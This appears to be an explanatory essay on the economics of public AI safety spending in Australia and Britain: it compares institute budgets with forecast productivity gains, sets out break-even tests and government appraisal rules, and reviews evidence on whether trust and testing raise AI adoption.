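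For the low end of the range, they assumed that AI would spread as slowly as electricity did and have the abilities that language models had in 2023. For the high end, they assumed that it would spread as fast as mobile phones did and have extra software to extend its abilities. Britain had no adoption survey comparable with those of most other countries, so they inferred its current adoption from its skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries.

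Reeves's "up to £140 billion" looks more like the bottom of the OECD's range than the top. Britain produces about £3 trillion a year. If its productivity grew 0.4 percentage points faster for ten years, the bottom of the range, its output would end up about 4 per cent higher. That is £120 billion at today's size and perhaps £140 billion in the larger economy of 2035. At 1.3 points, the top of the range, the gain would be nearly 14 per cent, or more than £400 billion. The Treasury may have used some other calculation, but Reeves did not give one.

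Other official forecasts are mostly lower than the OECD's top figure. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's budget watchdog, expects a lift of up to 0.8 percentage points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The watchdog calls the effect highly uncertain and expects most of it to come in the second half of the decade.

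*Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year for total factor productivity growth. The OECD's range is much higher, partly because it measures labour productivity growth instead. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, gives a forecast of 0.25 to 0.6 points for total factor productivity growth, which is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Converted at the same rate, the estimate in the IMF paper becomes roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points.

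A forecast sounds much bigger when it adds up several years of gains. The consultancy BCG expects AI to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, less than in the OECD's comparable scenarios. BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* adds up the gains over a decade to get £400 billion to £1 trillion, the upper end of which is seven times the Chancellor's figure. In the tenth year alone, the gain from an extra 0.8 points of growth a year would be about £250 billion at the economy's present size.

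### Why some forecasts are much higher

Banks, consultancies and technology companies have published some of the highest estimates. In 2023, Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise American labour productivity by 15 per cent over ten years, with a range of 3 to 30 per cent. They included savings on labour costs, higher output from workers who keep their jobs, and new work for those who lose them. The Productivity Commission reports that gains in total factor productivity may be half to two thirds as large as gains in labour productivity. On that basis, the 15 per cent forecast is equivalent to a gain in total factor productivity of 7.5 to 10 per cent, at least fourteen times Acemoglu's figure.

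The research company Public First worked on two forecasts for Britain, one with Google and one for Microsoft. IET's *AI could boost the British economy by £400bn by 2030, Google says* reported that the Google forecast was equivalent to growth of 2.6 per cent a year, twice the top of the OECD's range. The Microsoft forecast was a gain of over £550 billion by 2035. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* estimates that taking five years longer to roll out AI would cut the 2035 figure by more than £150 billion.

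| Forecast | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia | A$45 billion to A$115 billion | Extra output in 2030 from generative AI |
| Productivity Commission | A$116 billion | Extra output in the tenth year |
| EY | A$95 billion to A$116 billion | Extra output by 2036 |
| Reeves | Up to £140 billion | Extra output by 2035, calculation not given |
| BCG | £400 billion to £1 trillion | Total extra output over ten years |
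| Google | £400 billion | Economic boost by 2030 |
| Public First, for Microsoft | Over £550 billion | Economic impact in 2035 |

There are credible reasons to expect larger gains than Acemoglu does, even though companies that sell AI have an interest in high forecasts. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so using AI will become profitable for more tasks. Most of the experiments behind the forecasts used models that are now old, so they may understate what current models can do. Aghion and Bunel also used a different method, comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions, and estimated a gain of 8 to 13 per cent over the decade.

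The case for lower forecasts is that gains on single tasks may not carry over to a whole economy. Businesses take time to reorganise. Workers who lose their jobs may move into less productive industries, and a lack of competition among AI companies could also hold back the gains.

The method assumes that AI makes existing work cheaper, but a few economists have asked what would happen if AI could do nearly all the work. Citing Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Filippucci and colleagues write that growth could be rapid and accelerating if AI surpassed people at every cognitive task.

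Normally, an economy can't keep growing quickly just by adding machines, because it runs short of people to work with them. If machines could also do the people's work, each year's output could pay for more machines, which would produce more output the next year. If AI did research too, the machines would keep improving and growth itself would speed up.

The main objection is that the work AI can't do will limit the gains from the work it can. Suppose AI instantly takes over half of all work at no cost, and every product needs both AI and human work in fixed proportions. Output doubles once people have moved to the half that AI can't do, then stops growing until AI improves. If AI took over 95 per cent of the work, output could rise twentyfold. The gains therefore depend heavily on how much work is left for people, and on how long tasks such as building factories and running clinical trials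 still take.

The forecasts that politicians quote do not include anything like this. Even the highest estimate in Bellon and colleagues' survey of the research is a 35 per cent rise in total factor productivity over a decade, or about 3 per cent a year, but they say current estimates could be too low because AI might speed up innovation.

### What AI has delivered so far

Experiments on particular tasks have found large gains. Customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour, and programmers with one finished a coding task in 56 per cent less time. The gains across whole economies have so far been much smaller. The Productivity Commission cites American survey evidence that AI may be saving 1.4 per cent of working hours. Gal reported in the University of Sydney article that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that its use accounted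 for less than 5 per cent of working hours and had raised labour productivity by less than 1 per cent.

Bellon and colleagues report that 34 per cent of British businesses used AI by mid-2025, almost double the share in 2023 and close to the American and European figures. They warn that adoption surveys are only a rough guide to effective use. A firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI counts the same as one whose staff use it to polish emails. EY reports that nearly 35 per cent of large Australian businesses used AI in 2024-25, against around 11 per cent of small ones.

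In a January 2026 EY survey, 82 per cent of Australian business leaders said their AI initiatives had brought stronger than expected revenue growth and efficiency. But they were judging their own projects, and a company's revenue can grow at a competitor's expense without any gain to the country.

The British government's own economists are more cautious. Reeves announced the AI Economics Institute in the speech where she quoted the £140 billion, but the institute (2026) wrote in its prospectus that evidence of gains for firms or for the economy "remains limited". It added that existing models tend to rely on untested assumptions about how AI's abilities turn into economic effects.

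Workers could benefit from AI without the gains appearing in national statistics. Someone who saves an hour on a report may take a longer lunch or spend the hour improving the report. Companies also have to spend money on retraining and reorganising before they see much benefit. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but forecasters could give the same reasons if their estimates were too high.

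### Costs, welfare and tax

Most published forecasts are closer to gross gains than to net ones. For example, part of the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion comes from extra equipment and buildings, and the Commission does not subtract their cost. Without that extra investment, a 2.3 per cent rise in total factor productivity would be worth about A$61 billion. The Commission gets nearly double this by dividing by labour's share of income, which assumes that businesses will respond to higher productivity by investing more.

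Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia made one deduction, assuming that 7 per cent of the hours AI frees up would be wasted because workers would not move to other tasks. According to the IET, Google's forecast for Britain made no allowance for the jobs and businesses that could disappear.

Output also differs from welfare, or how well off people are. A free chatbot that helps someone understand a diagnosis makes that person better off but adds little or nothing to GDP. The Productivity Commission cites research suggesting that properly counting free digital content would have raised measured American growth by 0.11 percentage points a year between 2005 and 2015. Conversely, if a hospital hires consultants to restore its computers after a cyberattack, their fees add to GDP, though patients are no better off than before the attack.

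Only part of any extra output reaches the government. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* estimated that rapid adoption of AI could generate up to £40 billion a year in tax revenue for Britain within a decade. Tax revenue is the relevant measure for claims that growth from AI will pay for the AI Security Institute. An appraisal of whether the institute benefits the country would also count gains to households and businesses.

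### Accidents and misuse

Neither the Productivity Commission nor the OECD economists subtract anything from their forecasts for accidents or misuse. The Commission's report lists criminal use, biological and chemical attacks and loss of control as dangers, but its A$116 billion estimate does not account for them.

Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia went a little further, writing that the benefits in all three scenarios "will only be achieved if" Australia manages certain risks, including privacy problems and misuse. This claim is much the same as the British Treasury's and has the same weakness, because they did not estimate how much of the A$115 billion would be lost if Australia managed the risks badly.

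Acemoglu's paper is a partial exception. He discusses new tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, which can add to output while making people worse off. His 0.53 per cent figure does not include these tasks. Bellon and colleagues find that Britain could lose a large amount of output if it lost some of its access to foreign AI models, but that loss would come from going without AI rather than from someone using it to do harm.

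Such harm would be difficult to add to the task-based method, which has no input for it. If hackers used AI to shut down a port for a week, AI could still help with the same tasks and save the same amount of labour on each, so the forecast gain would not change unless the attack put businesses off using AI.

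## What does the ratio of budget to projected gain prove?

The A$100 million a year that Chaney asked for and the forecast gain of A$115 billion a year are in a ratio of 1 to 1,150. The British ratio is similar. If the AI Security Institute spread its extra £120 million over three years, it would have £100 million a year, and the ratio of that budget to Reeves's £140 billion would be 1 to 1,400.

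The ratio of budget to projected gain doesn't show whether a safety institute does good or harm. An institute that prevented several disasters would have the same ratio as one with the same budget whose warnings scared every hospital in the country away from AI.

Campaigners for other kinds of spending can use the comparison just as well. In an article against cuts to American research, Fortune (2025) mentioned a forecast that AI would be worth $15.7 trillion by 2030, and then pointed out that the federal government spends well under $4 billion a year on AI research and development. That is a ratio of 1 to 3,900 or lower, so if a low ratio made a good case, AI research in general would have a case more than three times as good as Chaney's. (The $15.7 trillion, from the consultancy PwC, is a forecast for the whole world, which makes one country's budget look smaller still.)

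The ratio doesn't help a government decide how much to spend either. Australia's present A$7.5 million a year is about one part in 15,000 of the forecast gain. A budget of A$1 billion would be one part in 115, which still sounds modest. If a smaller ratio were always better, the A$7.5 million would be better than the A$100 million, and having no institute would be better than both.

### A break-even test

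The two numbers are more useful in a break-even analysis, which works out how large an effect a policy must have for its benefits to equal its cost. Public AI safety spending is worthwhile if

(a × G) + (p × L) > C × (1 + t)

The letters stand for the following:

- G is the net gain from AI in a year, after subtracting the costs of obtaining it.
- a is the added adoption, measured as the proportion by which the spending raises that gain. If the country would get 1 per cent less from AI without the spending, a is about 0.01. It is negative if the spending puts people off AI.
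- L is the size of a loss that the spending might prevent.
- p is the reduction in the probability of that loss during the year. If the chance falls from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, p is 0.01.
- C is the year's budget.
- t is the economic cost of raising each unit of tax, on top of the unit itself.

A tax on wages leads some people to work less, and a tax on profits leads some companies to invest less, so the economy loses more than the government collects. Estimates of the extra loss vary a lot. American budget guidance from 1992 suggests 25 cents per dollar, which makes the full cost of an A$100 million programme A$125 million.

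The economic cost of safety spending also depends on where the money comes from. The economist Charles Jones suggested in an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, could fund safety research. This tax could have a lower economic cost than a tax on wages if it mainly discouraged reckless development, but a higher one if it slowed useful adoption and so reduced the gain that the research was supposed to protect.

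Suppose first that the spending has no effect on losses, so that all of its benefit comes through adoption. The Federation of American Scientists expects unreliable AI systems to reduce beneficial uses, so such an effect is at least possible. Australia then breaks even when a × A$115 billion equals A$125 million, which makes a about 0.11 per cent. This is the budget-to-gain ratio multiplied by 1.25 to account for the cost of taxation. Without that cost, the ratio is the proportion by which the spending would have to raise the gain to pay for itself.

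In the fastest scenario from Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, a full-time employee would use generative AI for about five and a half hours of a 38-hour week. If the economic gain rises in proportion to use, as it nearly does across their scenarios, A$100 million of safety spending would pay for itself by adding about 22 seconds of use a week per employee.

Britain's spending of £100 million a year has to raise the projected gain by 0.09 per cent to cover its cost. For the extra £120 million alone, the required increase depends on how fast the institute spends it. At £40 million a year, the gain has to rise by 0.036 per cent, but if the institute spent everything in one year, that year's gain would have to rise by 0.107 per cent. No spending period has been published, so the required increase is uncertain by a factor of three, apart from any uncertainty about AI itself.

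The spending can also pay for itself by both raising the gain and preventing losses. If Australia's institute raised the gain by 0.05 per cent, that would be worth A$57.5 million. To break even, it would then need to prevent another A$67.5 million in expected losses, which it could do by cutting the yearly chance of a A$10 billion loss by about 0.7 percentage points.

### Less favourable numbers

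Both countries' figures use optimistic forecasts. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and makes the assumptions more pessimistic. Every row assumes that the spending prevents no losses.

| Assumption | Required rise in Australia's gain | Required rise in Britain's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 million a year against the politicians' figures | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Raising taxes costs an extra 25% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
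| The gain is ten times smaller | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Half of the gain goes on the costs of obtaining it | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| The benefit arrives ten years after the spending | 4.3% | 2.5% |

A tenfold cut is larger than most economists' doubts would justify. Converting Acemoglu's 0.53 per cent to Australian output by the Productivity Commission's method gives about A$27 billion a year, more than twice the A$11.5 billion in the third row. Halving the gain to cover costs is less extreme, since nearly half of the Commission's A$116 billion depends on extra investment that businesses would have to fund. The last row differs between the countries because Australian guidance has long recommended discounting at 7 per cent a year and British guidance at 3.5 per cent.

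So the required effect can rise almost fiftyfold without any change in what the institute does. At 0.1 per cent, most people would probably accept without evidence that the institute has that effect. At 4 per cent they should want evidence, because a few hundred officials would have to be responsible for one twenty-fifth of a country's gains from AI. Researchers would at least have some hope of detecting a 4 per cent effect, whereas nobody is going to detect a change of 0.1 per cent when national forecasts differ tenfold.

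### Breaking even by preventing losses

If the spending does nothing for adoption, it has to pay for itself through the losses it prevents. An analyst can work out how effective a measure must be to cover its cost without predicting how effective it will be, and readers can judge whether that level is believable. The American research organisation RAND applied this kind of reasoning to AI in an October 2025 report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. RAND describes the report as exploring what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

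Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, explains that the earlier report used cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as analogies for possible AI incidents. The resulting scenarios had costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. For Australia's full cost of A$125 million a year, the break-even points across such a range are as follows:

| Cost of one incident | How often the spending must prevent one |
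|---|---|
| A$10 million | 12 or 13 times a year |
| A$100 million | Five times every four years |
| A$1 billion | Once every 8 years |
| A$10 billion | Once every 80 years |
| A$100 billion | Once every 800 years |

The institute could break even by preventing a mix of small and large attacks, not counting any that a bank's own engineers would have stopped.

The claims in the table get harder to check as the losses get larger. If the institute claims to prevent a dozen A$10 million frauds a year, investigators can compare the number of frauds before and after it begins a type of work, or compare businesses that followed its advice with those that did not. No record of Australian incidents could show whether it is preventing one A$10 billion disaster every 80 years. For large losses, the argument has to rely on reasoning about how a disaster would happen and where a test or warning would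 interrupt it.

Some losses are deaths, which appraisers value using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount policymakers assign to small reductions in the risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. Australia uses a little under A$6 million, so the A$100 million a year would pay for itself by preventing about 20 deaths a year, even if it had no other benefit.

An accident can also reduce adoption, which connects the two halves of the formula. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, told Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident in the United States could end the country's lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back the acceptance of nuclear power. If he is right, preventing the accident avoids the damage and also preserves the gain from AI that people would otherwise have given up. An appraiser can count both benefits as long as the estimate of L excludes the lost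 adoption.

None of this shows how large p is. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar write in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) that it remains uncertain how well the various measures against such harms work. The model in Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) can justify far larger budgets than any government has proposed, but its highest figure depends on how effective the spending is.

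### Where the comparison misleads

Chaney's ratio covers the whole A$100 million, but the decision concerns only the extra A$92.5 million. Suppose an institute with A$100 million would raise the gain by 0.2 per cent, or A$230 million a year. That exceeds its cost, which is A$125 million once the cost of taxation is included. But if the existing A$7.5 million would achieve three quarters of that effect, the other A$92.5 million would add only A$57.5 million a year and cost about A$116 million on the same basis. In that case, the government should keep its small institute and refuse the increase.

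Early money often achieves more than later money, because a new institute can start with the most dangerous models and the easiest tests. But a team that is too small to test a model before its release may achieve almost nothing until it grows. IFP's smaller version of CAISI, for example, would provide little of the benefit of the planned clearing house, most of which would come only with millions more in funding. An advocate of a larger budget can reasonably argue that a country's spending is below such a threshold, but has to say what the threshold is.

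A second problem is that most of the gain would probably come without the spending. Businesses use AI to save money, and the companies that sell it already have a reason to make it reliable, since they lose customers if it fails. The break-even formula accounts for this, because *a* covers only the part of the gain that depends on the spending. But a reader who sees A$100 million beside A$115 billion can easily conclude that the spending would produce the whole gain.

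Supporters of public spending reply that the market provides too little safety. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that progress in checking AI systems lags behind the risks, that this gap will not close without outside intervention, and that philanthropy is too limited to close it. Competition partly supports this view. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business that each AI company believes slowing down would not stop the others and that it may be safer than they are, so it might as well stay in the race. A company in that position will fix faults that annoy its customers, but it has less reason to pay to protect people who aren't its customers.

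ARI also says that research funding from the National Institutes of Health increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This is evidence that public research money can add to private money instead of replacing it, but it doesn't show that publicly funded testing of AI models would have the same effect. AI companies already test their own models, and they could do less testing if a good public institute did it too.

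The effect required is also larger when the forecasts are converted from gross gains to net ones. Jackson thinks that countries should compete for the largest net benefit from AI. He compares adoption to a marathon in which accidents and misuse are buckets of stones the runners carry, and suggests that a country which adopts AI later but manages the risks better could overtake an early leader. In a hypothetical example, one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 a year to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20. The second country catches up eight years after the first one started, when each has accumulated a net gain of 480.

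Subtracting the cost of accidents from the forecast can strengthen the case for safety spending. If AI incidents cost Australia A$10 billion a year, the A$115 billion gain falls to A$105 billion, and the required effect on adoption rises slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12 per cent. But the institute could then also cover its full cost by preventing 1.25 per cent of the A$10 billion in losses. Subtracting costs such as new equipment and retraining doesn't strengthen the case in this way, because a safety institute can't do much to reduce them.

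Jackson's argument supports some kinds of safety spending better than others. He writes that lasting advantage depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them and the conditions around their use. On that view, Britain's Cyber Shield might protect the country's gains more than extra testing of models would. Jackson illustrates what resilience could be worth but doesn't measure it, because he assumes a large benefit from AI in all four of his scenarios and varies only the risks.

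Timing also distorts the ratio, which compares one year's cost with a gain that may be years away. The institute would need money every year until then, but there would also be gains in those years, which limits the distortion. Suppose Australia spends A$100 million in each of the next ten years while the annual gain rises evenly to the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion. The full cost is A$1.25 billion and the total gain is about A$640 billion, so the spending breaks even if it raises the gain by 0.2 per cent each year. Discounting at 7 per cent a year increases the break-even figure only to 0.22 per cent, because it shrinks the later costs as well as the later gains. Discounting matters much more for a single large payment now, such as a new laboratory whose benefits begin in the 2030s.

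Even a programme that more than covers its cost may be a poor choice if the same money would do more elsewhere. The Technology Policy Institute's *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) describe the aim of AI policy as getting the greatest net benefit from the available resources, or reaching a chosen outcome at the lowest cost. Comparing a budget with a forecast of economic gains doesn't show whether the spending achieves either aim.

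Fortune quotes a finding by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee that federally funded research earns annual returns of 25 to 40 per cent. If Australian research earned the same returns, and its results stayed useful for ten years, spending A$100 million on it would produce benefits with a present value of about A$175 million to A$280 million at a 7 per cent discount rate. To match that, the safety institute would have to raise the A$115 billion gain by 0.15 to 0.24 per cent instead of 0.11 per cent. That is still a small effect, so the comparison with other research doesn't rule out funding the institute. But the returns are averages over past projects, and the next research grant may earn less. A government can also fund both if each is worth more than it costs, at least until it reaches its limits on taxing and borrowing.

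Finally, if the case for safety spending rests on AI's expected gains, it weakens whenever an economist publishes a lower forecast, even though the danger may not have fallen. Criminals can attack hospitals with AI whether or not Australian businesses use it. Likewise, if new software doubled the gain from AI in accounting, Australia would not need twice as many biosecurity tests.

AI's economic gains and its dangers are partly linked. More capable AI will be more useful to both businesses and criminals, and wider adoption gives attackers more systems to interfere with. A forecast that is low because its author expects AI to stop improving is therefore some reason to expect less danger. But many forecasts are low for other reasons, such as slow reorganisation within companies, that do little to reduce misuse. It is better to estimate the losses separately than to assume that they rise and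 fall with the gains.

### What a low ratio establishes

One part of the advocates' argument is still correct: a budget that is tiny compared with the gain pays for itself if it raises the gain by a tiny proportion. A critic therefore can't defeat the case merely by showing that an institute would have little effect on the economy.

But a small proportional gain is not always easy to achieve. A$125 million is about one part in 21,000 of Australia's GDP, so spending that much on repainting the country's post boxes would be worthwhile if it raised output by one part in 21,000. No one expects it to, and the smallness of the fraction doesn't make it more likely. The programme has to produce A$125 million of benefit however large the economy is, so dividing that sum by a larger GDP makes the required gain look smaller but no easier to achieve.

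The size of the projected gain matters when the benefit of the spending would grow with it, as the benefit of an institute's work could. Finding a fault in a model that half of the country's businesses use, or helping health regulators approve AI tools a month sooner, is worth more when AI is doing more for those businesses and patients. The benefit of a coat of paint doesn't depend on AI in this way. The ratio is therefore of little use without a specific account of how the institute affects AI adoption across the economy.

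The spending could also reduce the gain. The Technology Policy Institute warns that regulation to prevent harm may also prevent innovation and its benefits. If raising the gain by 0.11 per cent is easy, lowering it by the same amount may be easy too, and that would cost Australia A$125 million a year on top of the full cost of the safety institute. Suppose the spending is equally likely to raise the gain by 0.5 per cent or to lower it by 0.4 per cent. The expected effect is a rise of 0.05 per cent, worth A$57.5 million, which is less than half of the full cost.

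### What official guidance requires

The ratio would not meet governments' rules for justifying spending. In Britain, these rules are in the *Green Book*, HM Treasury's guide to appraisal. A department that wants money for a programme writes a business case in five parts, covering the strategic reasons, the economics, the contracts, the budget and the management.

The Treasury's claim that AI's opportunities "will only be realised if" Britain is resilient would fit in the strategic part, where a department explains why the government should act. In the economic part, officials have to describe what would happen under existing plans and compare several options with that, including a cheap, minimal one. For the AI Security Institute, existing plans provide £60 million a year. The options might be to add £20 million or £40 million a year, or to spend the extra money helping hospitals repair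 their networks.

Officials then estimate each option's costs and benefits to the whole country. They leave out results that would have happened anyway and activity that a programme only moves from one place to another. If the institute hires a tester from a British AI company, for example, the country gains her work at the institute but loses the work she was doing before. Because officials tend to expect too much from their own projects, the Treasury tells them to adjust their estimates for optimism. It has long used a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, with lower rates for effects more than 30 years away.

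The *Green Book* also has a version of the break-even test. Officials work out "switching values", the values an uncertain input would have to reach for a different option to become the best one. They also describe important effects they can't value in money, and plan how to find out afterwards whether the programme worked. The *Green Book* has not normally required them to add the economic cost of raising taxes. Leaving out that cost lowers Britain's required effect in the first calculation from 0.09 per cent to 0.07 per cent.

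A department can meet these requirements without knowing exactly how likely an AI disaster is. It could give a range for the reduction in risk, show how large a reduction the institute needs to break even, and explain why officials think the true effect is larger. It would also have to state how many years the spending covers, which the public announcement did not. The government may well have a fuller business case for the £120 million, since departments often keep theirs private.

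In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for cost-benefit analysis in two documents. Circular A-94 covers federal programmes and so applies most directly to a body like CAISI, while Circular A-4 covers regulations. The standard test in the 1992 version of A-94 is net present value, which is discounted benefits minus discounted costs. Analysts count only the benefits and costs that the programme adds. They may not count the further output created when employees and suppliers spend their pay, since other uses of the money would do the same. Unless a programme pays for itself by saving the government money, they must also show the result with its public costs multiplied by 1.25.

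Presidents have disagreed about the discount rate. The Biden administration revised both circulars in 2023 and lowered the main rate to 2 per cent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the return of the 2003 version of A-4, which uses rates of 3 and 7 per cent, and his administration appears to have also gone back to the 1992 version of A-94, which uses 7 per cent. The change makes little difference to the present value of preventing a fraud next year. But the present value of preventing a $1 billion loss 50 years from now falls from about $370 million at 2 per cent to $34 million at 7 per cent.

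When analysts can't put a value on some of a rule's benefits, the 2003 version of A-4 recommends a break-even calculation of how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. That is a useful model for AI safety, although A-4 doesn't cover CAISI's budget because CAISI makes no rules. Neither circular binds Congress, which sets CAISI's funding and can increase it without any estimate of what the money would achieve.

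Australia may get a better appraisal of its planned regulator than of its institute. The government generally requires an impact analysis for major new regulation, in which officials describe the problem, compare several options and estimate the net benefit of each. A proposal only to increase the institute's funding could go through the ordinary budget process, where the main test is often cost.

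## Does public safety work speed up or slow down AI adoption?

Australia's proposed A$100 million institute would cover its full cost if it raised the country's gain from AI by about 0.11 per cent. Supporters usually expect the institute to do this by making AI safer, or making its safety easier to judge, so that people trust AI and use it more. Some evidence supports each step, but most of it is about what people say they would do. Nobody seems to have measured whether a safety institute changes how much a country uses AI.

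### Does testing help buyers judge AI?

Hidden faults can shrink a market, as the economist George Akerlof showed with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose half of the used cars in a town are sound and worth £5,000 to a buyer, and the other half are duds worth £1,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most £3,000, the average value. Owners who value their sound cars at £4,000 keep them, so only the duds are for sale. If an inspector whom everyone trusted told buyers which cars were sound, those cars would sell again.

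Businesses can also struggle to judge the quality of the AI they buy. In interviews for DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), someone at a small company said, "You don't know if you're buying something fantastic or not." In simulated markets for AI products, people adopt less when they can't tell good systems from poor ones.

Public tests can help adoption, and Brookings suggests NIST's facial recognition rankings as a model for testing general-purpose AI. The best programs failed to find the right face in about 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. Most of this improvement came from advances in machine learning rather than the tests, but the rankings showed which products had improved.

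But matching faces is a single task with a right answer, while a chatbot has thousands of uses. Much of the British institute's testing concerns misuse, such as whether a model will help someone make anthrax. That testing matters a great deal to the public, but an accountant can't learn from it whether the model will get a client's tax return wrong. When DSIT's interviewers asked businesses about the challenges of using AI safely, they most often named data security and the accuracy of AI's output. CAISI's standards for AI agents probably address those worries more directly than its tests for biological dangers do.

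### What the public says about trust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. Their report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), found that 54 per cent were wary of trusting AI, though 72 per cent accepted its use.

They also asked people whether they would be "more willing to trust an AI system" if it came with each of eight safeguards. On average, 83 per cent agreed. The most popular safeguard was the right to keep one's data out of the system, at 86 per cent. Checking by an independent third party, the safeguard closest to what an institute does, came last at 74 per cent.

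These figures are high, but it was easy for respondents to agree because they didn't have to pay for the safeguards or wait for them. Most respondents (83 per cent) knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, so they are unlikely to know which models its institute has tested.

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to compare predictors of trust in AI. The strongest was institutional, with a coefficient of 0.62, against 0.23 for the benefits people expect from AI and -0.08 for their worries about its risks. This gives only limited support for public oversight, because the institutional measure combines a belief that current laws are adequate with confidence in companies, universities and governments to use AI well. It is also unclear from the survey whether these beliefs came before trust in AI, since people who already like AI may simply assume that the laws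 are fine.

Even if an institute raises trust in AI, people may not use it more. In the richer countries in the survey, 39 per cent of people trusted AI but 58 per cent used it regularly. Zawya carried a KPMG press release on the survey under a headline about trust dipping while adoption rose. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues that the United States will be slower to take up AI's most valuable uses because only 32 per cent of Americans trust it. That could still be true, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes might not want AI to read their cancer scan. But low trust doesn't by itself show how much adoption a country is losing.

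### What businesses say holds them back

Between February and May 2025, DSIT's researchers telephoned 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees and asked which factors, if any, prevented them from adopting AI or had done so in the past. They then asked how significant each of those factors was. Multiplying the share of businesses that named a barrier by the share of those that called it significant gives the approximate share of all businesses for which it was significant.

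| Barrier | Businesses that named it | Of those, share calling it significant | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools for developing AI | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Projects too complex | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

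Across all businesses, ethical concerns matter about as much as cost as a barrier to AI adoption, and less than half as much as having no use for AI. DSIT calls them the most significant barrier, but that holds only among the businesses that had such concerns. Its list of barriers also had no option for safety or trust, and an ethical concern could just as well be about job losses.

DSIT asked about trust in 100 follow-up interviews, and most businesses said that their concerns had not stopped or delayed them from adopting AI. Among the few exceptions, some had been wary since reading about hacking, and a transport company tried AI cameras on its lorries but found them too unreliable to install more widely.

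The ONS, Britain's statistics office, asked businesses in June 2026 what had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Of those with ten or more employees, 41 per cent reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was among the most common problems, affecting about 18 per cent of businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7 and 14 per cent of businesses, depending on size, cited cost. Fewer mentioned regulation or employees' concerns.

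SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* covers a May 2026 survey of 1,320 smaller British businesses, whose headline findings list trust, cost and skills as the barriers to using AI. This is some evidence that trust matters to businesses, but neither official survey puts it above skills or the lack of a use for AI.

Such surveys may understate the effect of distrust. A manager who thinks AI is unreliable may never look for a use for it, and then truthfully tell an interviewer that the business hasn't found one.

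### Experiments with labels

Unlike surveys, experiments can test whether evidence of safety changes people's minds. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides whom to interview. Some participants saw a label certifying that the system was trustworthy. Participants then rated their intention to use MyJob on a seven-point scale.

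In the first experiment, with 128 mostly young people recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised intentions by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232 people, a more detailed label raised them by about 2.5 points. But when the researchers showed the detailed label to a broader British sample of 846 people, intentions rose by only about 0.55 points. This effect was roughly the same for a system that recommends music as for one that screens job applicants.

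That is still an effect, but MyJob doesn't exist, so the researchers couldn't observe whether anyone used it. Real job applicants rarely have a choice, since the employer picks the software. Participants who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. Labels could therefore shift customers between products without increasing total AI use by much.

Other results are less encouraging. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind them. A seal from a respected public institute might therefore raise trust. But the AI vendor OwnYourAI summarises an experiment in which an unreliable system lost more trust if it had a certificate. If an institute approved a model that later failed, it might damage trust more than if it had said nothing.

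Restaurants provide better evidence of how people behave with real money. Los Angeles County began requiring them to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that an A raised a restaurant's revenue by about 6 per cent. They also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, attributed that fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region. So the grades seem to have changed where people ate, whether or not they made the food safer. However, a safety institute's technical report is much harder to use than a letter grade.

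### Nuclear power, aviation and medicines

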